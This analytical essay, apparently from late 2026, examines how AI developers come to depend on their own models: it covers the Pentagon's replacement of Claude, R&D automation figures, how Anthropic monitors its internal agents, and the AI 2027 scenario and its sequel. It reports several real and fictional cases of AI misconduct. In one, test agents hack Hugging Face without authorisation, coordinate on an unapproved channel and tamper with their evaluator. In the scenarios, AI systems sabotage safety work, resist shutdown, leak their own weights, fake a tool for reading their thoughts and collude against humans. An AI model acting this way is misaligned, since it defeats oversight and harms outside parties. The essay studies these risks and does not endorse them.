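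The new suppliers' terms may differ less from Anthropic's than the dispute suggests. OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed to any lawful use, according to Michigan Public, yet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that he shared Anthropic's red lines. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI published principles in July under which its Pentagon contracts allow neither mass domestic surveillance nor the direction of autonomous weapons. If OpenAI's description is right, it is hard to tell how much the department gained on the point it had fought over.

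Competition could still weaken such limits. AI companies could undercut one another by offering a government fewer restrictions, much as Mohseni's human groups undercut one another for an AI's business. That would be a problem for Forethought, which also wants developers to build systems that refuse to help with a coup, because a leader planning one would have reason to replace any supplier whose model refused. The department can fairly answer that an unelected company is poorly suited to guard the constitution. Limits set by Congress would apply to every supplier, and OpenAI has backed legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

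A second supplier also helps little when the first can do something nobody else can, as with the inputs that gave leverage in Mohseni's model. Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws in software, may be such a case. In May, Michael called Mythos a separate matter of national security because of its unusual abilities, while his department was removing Claude.

On 1 December Anthropic began offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that some participants in an earlier pilot found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. The contractor Booz Allen said one analyst using an earlier version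 of the model reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. Civilian agencies that come to rely on this speed could find Anthropic as hard to replace as the Pentagon did, even while the Pentagon's ban remains in force.

Buying from more companies also does not reduce dependence on AI itself. One official told Vincent that he would not let his team into his office with a product they had not run through AI at least once. Another said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which lacked the tools to build agents. This is one person's impression, and it compares working environments more than models, but it suggests that staff will press strongly for deeper integration.

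In March some staff could still fall back on Excel because they had learned the work before Claude arrived, and because only some of it had to continue at the same speed. Analysts who have only ever checked an AI's list of targets would have less to fall back on, and spare models would not replace the missing skill. Keeping people in practice means doing some work more slowly than the available systems allow, which a military is least willing to do during a war.

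## AI companies that use their own models to outpace rivals

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other companies sold similar models, but an AI developer that uses its current model to help build the next one is its own supplier. The faction here is a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, the rival is another developer or China, and the helper is the developer's own model. When the developer gives its model more work or more permissions, no other firm gains power over the developer, except those that provide its computers. If a helper gains power that the developer loses, that helper has to be the AI system itself.

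### Why competition widens the model's role

A developer that hands coding and experiments to its model gets the next model sooner. That model can do more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. In the extreme case, an AI would design and train its successor without people, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build the next one. A company that stops to check may fall further behind with every round its competitors complete.

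Two Anthropic staff wrote in *When AI builds itself*, published by the company in June 2026, that an effective slowdown would probably be good. But they thought a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They expected Anthropic to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Verification would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

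Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democracies, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to let evaluators in too.

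Amodei's essay also argues for continuing to build AI, because not building it either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. According to thezvi's newsletter post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in a sequel in November, partly for this reason.

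In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. If every developer slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its lead. The company therefore has an interest in the proposed slowdown, although that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Engineers give Claude more work because it saves them effort, and they would probably do so even at a company with no competitors. Competition matters more when caution would take time, such as when a company is deciding whether to test a new model for another month before letting it work on the next one.

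### How much of the work Claude does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share is measured in lines of code and is probably a little low, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author and the remainder includes code that other software generated. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, however. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

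Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a newer measure, covers research as well as code. Its scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI at least collaborated with people in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

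Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to judge AI-made work among the problems Anthropic acknowledges, along with the lack of a standard method. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, the index will be too high.

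OpenAI made a similar claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress" (quoted in The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

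Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to make a small training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showing models the work up to that point and asking what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. So people still contribute a good deal by choosing what to work on, even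 if they write little of the code.

### Whether research is moving faster

A model could do a large share of an AI company's work without making the company much faster, so Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of progress itself. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI doing research, not from more computing power or other inputs. Rodriguez reports that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development.

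The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

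Estimates of the speed rose over the autumn as newer models entered the data.

| Source | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's benchmark estimate, 5 November | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, 9 November | this model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
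| Anthropic's amended prospectus, 10 November | threshold met, on the basis of expected future models |

The September figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's published evidence in September did not establish a doubling. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two November documents concerns a single model and the other concerns Anthropic's expectations about its overall progress, which explains why they seem to conflict. Anthropic explicitly states in the prospectus that it did not base its decision on what it had observed in current models.

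Anthropic's earlier public statements seem to have been too reassuring. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

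The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that they might exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. If AI caused only 80 per cent of the increase, it raised the speed from 1 to about 1.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, or that its own index underrated its earlier models.

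The larger disagreement is about whether the gains will compound. Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic, by contrast, cites Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people still have to do work that took half of the original time, the project can go at most twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

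Staff surveys are consistent with a weak feedback loop. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company as a whole was moving only about twice as fast. Speeding up 55 per cent of the work twelvefold would be enough to double the company's speed. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, so the gap may partly reflect exaggeration.

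METR's estimates also give a rough idea of how much Anthropic depends on Claude. If progress now runs at 2 times the old rate and would fall to 1.2 times without AI, losing AI would cut Anthropic's current speed by 40 per cent. A rival that kept its own AI and moved at Anthropic's present pace would then make as much progress in about seven months as Anthropic made in a year. The loss could be larger if staff had forgotten how to do the work. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code for about five months.

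### Data centres and the race

The model also gains infrastructure when its developer competes. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Much of this pays for data centres. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's xAI had already raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development when Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September.

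American politicians and executives often present such investment as part of a contest with China. Rendall and colleagues quote a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop human-level AI. They also cite President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and Mark Zuckerberg's support in August 2026 for actions that speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals. But cloud companies also build data centres because customers pay to use them, so rivalry can't explain all of the spending.

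A data centre adds to a model's capability only while somebody runs the model there, and the owner can run a different model on the same chips. Building infrastructure for an AI helper is therefore safer than giving it permissions that nobody remembers how to revoke. But a company that has borrowed or raised billions for computers has to keep them in use, which makes a long pause more expensive.

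### Who checks the agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. The monitor blocked more than 20,000 of the roughly one billion decisions the agents made that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' activity afterwards. It flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and sent about 50 of the most serious to people.

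People therefore read only one in every 2,000 transcripts that the second system flags. That may be sensible if the monitors work well, but adding more monitors will not help much if they share a blind spot with the agents. Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing power for safety in a sample week in July, although some safety work needs people more than computers.

Outside checks would matter more in this situation, but competition limits them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

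Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show others how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He accepted that withholding them would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check.

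This is a reasonable argument for each company alone, but it leaves the public depending on what a developer lets evaluators publish. Developers have also not fully kept their promise to give permanent evaluators the same access as employees, thezvi writes, because they have intellectual property to protect. A company worried about its rivals thus has a reason to give its model more access than it gives the people who might check the model.

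### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone's authorization. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

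In an independent investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 joined the attack. The test had given the agents the means to attack practice targets, and the agents themselves gained a way to communicate and access to the systems of a company outside the test.

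METR thought that the agents were trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked, more than to steal the answers. According to Outlook India's summary, Amodei also said that they tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. This suggests that they were pursuing a score. Access to Hugging Face was useful to them for the test, and would have lost most of its value once the test was over.

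The motive made little difference to Hugging Face, but it matters for judging whether an AI gains power by helping. Treating a model as a party to a bargain assumes, among other things, that its copies can act together, that it can act against its operators and that it keeps what it gains. The incident supports the first two assumptions, because hundreds of agents worked towards one result and broke limits that OpenAI had set, though some 500 others did not join in. The case for the third is much weaker, because an agent that acts only to get a high score gains nothing by keeping its access after the scoring ends.

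The distinction between a model that pursues only good results on its task and one that seeks power for itself may become less useful as tasks get longer. An agent with a month to complete a research project could improve its score by keeping a password, a hidden channel or spare computing power for the whole month. If companies judge models by results over a year, a model that pursues only those results will have reason to seek lasting access. It would then behave much like a model that seeks power for itself, at least until the year ended.

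Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, more capable agents with bad aims could build networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to The Indian Express. He heads Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but he acknowledged less severe incidents elsewhere, including at his own company.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after these incidents, which gives some idea of how easily a developer can do without its model's help.

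| Date | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results | Until 28 August |
| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
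| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

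The August pauses were short. If OpenAI was progressing as quickly as METR thinks Anthropic was, two weeks without training would have set it back by about a month of progress at the old rate. OpenAI still began releasing its main new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. It probably gave up more by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished product that it could have sold.

Most of these measures did not test whether a company could manage without its AI's help. A company that stops training its next model can still use its current one to write code and analyse experiments. Anthropic's pause did not require its engineers to work without Claude. OpenAI's September measure came closer, since stopping its best models from using tools would also stop much of the research work they do, though its older models could presumably have taken over some of it. The Pentagon's removal of Claude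 was a harder test, because the department had to replace it completely.

Withholding a model from the public is easier still. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities out of public use. A developer that does this gives up sales but can still use the model for research. The fastest progress METR measured at Anthropic came from models the company had not released, so customers might see a slowdown while the models' role inside the company continued to grow.

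There is no direct evidence that fear of rivals ended OpenAI's August pause or delayed its September one. OpenAI stopped in August before Amodei had called for a slowdown, which suggests that a developer can pause alone for a short time. In September it could expect more sympathy, since Amodei, the head of its main competitor, had just asked everyone to go more slowly. But Anthropic did not stop training. The Indian Express reports that one of the unreleased models METR examined finished training in September or October. This was consistent with Amodei's call, since he had said that pacing did not mean halting training, but OpenAI was losing time while Anthropic moved ahead.

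Snidal found that concern about relative gains fades when there are many competitors, but only a few companies can train the most capable models, so his argument is least reassuring here. A developer that goes without its model's help for three months gives each rival three months to catch up or pull further ahead. A rival would need only a small lead to win the developer's customers and staff. In Fearon's game about territory, small concessions continue because no single one is worth a fight, and a developer faces a similar choice each time it considers giving its model a little more of the research. At Anthropic, the share of research that Claude leads rose by an average of about four percentage points a month between February and August.

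## The AI 2027 scenario and its 2026 sequel

A developer that gives its model a little more of the research each month may eventually be unable to take the work back. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed forecast, written as fiction, of how that could happen. In one ending the United States keeps racing China, and in the other it slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo had earlier compared AI to the conquistadors.

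The leading American developer in the story is a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5. Its Chinese competitor is DeepCent. The faction is OpenBrain at first, and later includes the American government. The rival is China, and the helper is the AI system.

### How the AI gets each role

OpenBrain makes Agent-1 especially good at AI research because it wants to outpace both China and its American competitors. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, which makes the US government more anxious about the race. By June, copies of Agent-3 do most of OpenBrain's research, and the company's algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI.

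Agent-4 arrives in September. It is misaligned: its goals differ from the ones its developer, OpenBrain, intended. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks much more than honesty, so it wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. Because Agent-4 is a superb hacker and Chinese spies are a constant danger, OpenBrain lets it run the company's cybersecurity, which includes guarding the computers it runs on.

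Researchers soon find that Agent-4 does some safety work better when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests.

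| Date | New role for the AI | Who grants it | The reason involving China | What the AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to mid-2027 | Most AI research | OpenBrain | Staying ahead of DeepCent | Dependence |
| By September 2027 | Cybersecurity | OpenBrain | Chinese spying | Access |
| November 2027 | Lobbying, weapons research, cyberattacks, running power plants and data centres | The committee | A chance to win decisively | Access |
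| December 2027 | Adviser to senior politicians and commanders | The administration | The continuing race | Information, dependence |
| 2028 | A large part in the armed forces | Military leaders | New Chinese weapons | Access |
| 2028 | Planner of factories in special economic zones | The government, with private investors | A faster military build-up | Infrastructure |
| 2029 | A joint successor on both countries' AI chips | Both governments | Ending the arms race | Infrastructure, and no rival AI |

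Fear of losing explains the October vote better than it explains the events of November. By then DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Their question is consistent with Grieco's formula, in which a state that cares about gaps in gains benefits from widening its lead as well as from closing a deficit.

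In 2028, American commanders learn of the threat from Agent-5, which tells them that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying weapons. DeepCent's AI gives the same warning about America in Beijing. Each warning becomes true because the other side acts on the warning it received. In the worked example, a small rise in concern about the rival was enough to make a faction accept help, and here the AI offering help can cause that rise. The summary of *AI 2027* describes the race as the AI's "excuse" for wider deployment, but adds that people wanted to deploy it anyway.

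### When withdrawal stops being possible

Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last plausible chance for human control in December 2027. Agent-5 does not attempt a coup that month, because people could probably still switch it off. They also have nuclear weapons and far more physical power than it does.

They don't use that power because they see no reason to. Most officials with access to Agent-5 talk to it for hours every day. Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it and has built a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless.

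People later lose the physical ability to withdraw because of the special economic zones, where governments waive ordinary regulations and the AI plans production. Displaced workers build the factories while Agent-5 instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories, and by the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month. In Mohseni's terms, each factory raises θ, the AI's independence from people. The robot economy needs large supplies from the human one at first, but by late 2029 only a few niche industries still sell to it, for example by supplying old equipment for scrap.

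The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, with other suppliers already under contract. In the race ending, humans lose control only about three months after the first clear warnings about Agent-4. OpenBrain could return to Agent-3 faster than that, but a government that had waited until December to look for a replacement would have been too late.

### The agreement between the AIs

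DeepCent's AI is also misaligned and recognises what Agent-5 is doing. Although the two have different goals, they agree to support each other against the humans. In 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which both countries will replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The public believes Consensus-1 will serve both nations, but it serves the two AIs.

The treaty deals with the commitment problem by changing who controls the means of fighting. If one side breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of its chips already run the new AI, it has to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as its opponent. Humans could use the same method if they could check what the new AI was built to do, but in this ending they rely on the AIs to tell them.

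Consensus-1 waits to turn on people because its chance of success keeps growing. In 2030, when people get in the way of its expansion, it kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Machiavelli considered auxiliaries dangerous because they were united under someone else's orders, but in this ending the AIs that helped two enemies unite with each other.

### Spending the lead on safety

In the slowdown ending, two committee members vote differently, which reverses the 6–4 result. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, which forces them to communicate in English. Researchers then isolate older copies and ask each one the same detailed questions. Because the copies can't coordinate their answers, their lies contradict each other, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

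Its replacement, Safer-1, also reasons in English, so people can follow most of its thinking. But it speeds up AI research only by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

America can do this because it can make up the lost time with more computing power. The president uses emergency powers to sell most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 per cent. China has about 10 per cent. By February OpenBrain's AI speeds up research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's. DeepCent suspects that its model is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick fix that doesn't work.

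In July 2028, DeepCent's AI secretly offers to betray China. OpenBrain's latest model, Safer-4, is loyal and reports the whole conversation to the White House. The two AIs divide the resources of space, with most going to the American side, and again design a Consensus-1 to enforce the deal. Around 2030, DeepCent's AI helps a pro-democracy movement overthrow the Chinese government.

As Aschenbrenner hoped, an American lead gives time for safety work here, but the time is enough only because alignment research succeeds within about three months. Some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, whose safety case the AIs mostly wrote, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind. Afterwards, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending, though they think slowing down is the better choice.

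### More competitors and an AI that resists

A sequel from early 2026, written with help from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when it expects to be shut down. The sequel also assumes that alignment is slightly easier, that the American government is more competent and that AIs are more persuasive.

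Competition between the companies has mixed effects. Under pressure to sell, NeuroMorph releases a model that removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. But the deaths lead to more oversight, and when tests suggest that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, the president can replace it with Elaris's trustworthy model, Elara-3, and orders Agent-4 shut down.

By then Agent-4 has deliberately let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Agent-4 later publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, so that any government with enough computers can run it. It tells leaders in several dozen countries that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and it offers them technology to help them keep up.

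Washington responds by offering other countries 15 per cent of America's AI computing power and access to Elara-3 if they let inspectors look for Agent-4. More than a dozen, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse because they would still depend on the United States. They start using Agent-4 for minor tasks, believing they can switch it off. Meanwhile, Agent-4 helps criminals and terrorists, which gives its hosts more reason to use it for policing and cyberdefence. Many eventually let it aim their drones and missiles.

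After an Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre fails to start a wider war, the two misaligned AIs contact Elara-3 and use their hosts as leverage in negotiations. The three agree that DeepCent's AI will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of America and its allies. Elara-3 tells the White House about the deal, but the other two tell their sponsors only about a public arms-control treaty. Elara-3 later helps overthrow China's government and other authoritarian regimes.

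The terms are surprising, because the misaligned AIs had put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent. In the bargaining model used earlier, a faction concedes at most the AI's chance of winning plus the faction's own loss from fighting. America would therefore give up 75 per cent only if its loss from a war were equivalent to at least 65 per cent of the prize. The sequel justifies the division by assuming that Elara-3 hates destruction and would rather accept a small share than risk everything, while the other two AIs are willing to gamble. People might well value a quarter of the universe almost as much as all of it, but they would get much more from the same balance of power if Elara-3 were less cautious.

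The sequel isn't independent evidence that rival AIs would settle their conflict by building a common successor. Its author took Consensus-1 from AI 2027 after two other endings ran into problems, and chose to have the deal hold partly because a world war was harder to model.

### An AI that offers itself to weak governments

Agent-4's offer resembles the one in Lukas Gloor's 2016 scenario, where an AI tries to survive by promising weak governments world domination. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives a reason to take the survival motive seriously, since a smarter-than-human AI would plausibly be better than people at preserving itself and its goals. Officials in AI 2027 similarly worry that a rogue AI could escape and ally with a foreign adversary for protection.

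Lieshout's point about alliances implies that a weak government might accept such an offer if it otherwise expects defeat or irrelevance. It may also care less about the AI's future gains, since it expects to have little power either way.

Agent-4's promise in the sequel is easier to believe than the one in Gloor's scenario. An AI can offer several governments protection from American dominance at once, but it can't help them all dominate the world. Such protection would appeal to Grieco's defensive states as well as to ambitious ones. But neither promise is binding, and a government with a copy of the AI can decide where to run it but can't change its goals.

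Weak governments also have less to offer an AI. The sequel acknowledges that Agent-4's hosts have far less computing power than the United States, so they can't keep up for long. Gloor's AI would face the same problem, and might choose a stronger sponsor that was losing a race rather than a desperate one with few computers.

### What rivalry explains and what it doesn't

Concern about relative gains makes several steps of AI 2027 plausible. Companies automate research because their competitors do, and a government with a two-month lead hesitates to pause. The side that is behind wants a treaty more than the side that is ahead does. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, one of the scenario's co-authors expects AI hacking in particular to get governments involved and weaken the case for a pause, and sums up the argument against pausing as "we can't let China's army of auto-hackers get ahead of ours!"

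The reason China doesn't attack in the race ending is less obvious. Its leaders believe that a more advanced American AI could overthrow them, and in Powell's model a declining party may fight before such a shift in power. But in that model no shift is large enough to justify a war that destroys half of what is at stake, and a nuclear war could destroy more. China's restraint is therefore consistent with the theory, although in the slowdown ending it seriously considers war.

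Rivalry can't explain why the AI has goals of its own, or why its many copies pursue them together. *AI 2027* also assumes that Agent-4 needs only weeks to build a successor that reliably serves its maker's goals, which its own developers couldn't do. Agent-4's advantages are 300,000 copies that think much faster than people, and a growing understanding of its own mind. Detection is also uncertain, because Agent-4 reasons in a form that people can't read. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that automate research still reason mostly in honest English.

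Persuasion is a smaller problem for the scenario than it seems. Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid claiming that a superintelligence could convince anyone of anything, and argue that the story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is convincing for the November decision, because the committee already wants what Agent-5 proposes. It is less convincing for 2028, when the AI has to keep the trust of the whole government, the armed forces and the public at the same time. The AI in the story also fakes the safety evidence, which an ordinary lobbyist couldn't do.

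The speed of industrial growth determines how long people keep their leverage. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the special zones, working alone, would double their output in about a year, whereas the world economy takes about twenty years. They point out that a car factory already produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make the mines, power stations or chip plants that a robot economy would also need. Output that doubles every year is four times as large after two years. If it doubled every five years, it would grow by only about a third in that time, and the AI would need human suppliers for much longer.

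A reader of the sequel asked how control passes from the companies that own the computers to the AIs that run on them. Another reader replied that it happens once enough military power is loyal to the AI to stop anyone from taking the resources back. If that is right, the armed forces and robot factories matter more than the research that the story begins with. A company could hand all its research over to AIs and still recover control if people still controlled the weapons and the electricity.

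### One story among many

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is, because each step looks reasonable once the reader has accepted the one before. If the race ending needed ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones, the whole sequence would have about an 11 per cent chance. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios rather than one, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that governments can test their policies against them.

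Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that vague claims about the future are hard to check, and that being specific exposed questions they would otherwise have missed. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, though exercises built on the same assumptions may all go wrong in the same way. They also offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios, and say they aren't particularly attached to this version. If one path had an 11 per cent chance, the overall chance of losing control would be higher, since other paths could lead to the same result.

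In July 2025 they also pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do all the coding that a top company's best engineer does, by a year and a half. In a note added that November, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A delay alone does little to weaken the argument. The sequel keeps the original dates for convenience and predicts similar events if the story happens in 2030 or 2035, because the events depend more on how fast AI improves once it automates research than on the date.

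That speed is very uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the move from an AI that is a competent research engineer to one that is better than people at everything could be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. At the slowest speed in that range, the three months between the first clear warnings and the loss of control would become fifteen, about twice as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude.

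METR's study of Anthropic allows a rough comparison with the scenario's early stages. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, two to three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast in March. METR's estimates imply that by October 2026 AI had raised the speed of all progress at Anthropic to about 1.8 times the old rate. If better algorithms normally supply half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, AI would have to make them improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure for January 2027. But METR's range converts to about 1.5 to 4 times, which would fit any point from early 2026 to March 2027. OpenBrain's figure rises from 4 to about 50 between March and September 2027, and most of the danger in the story depends on that jump.
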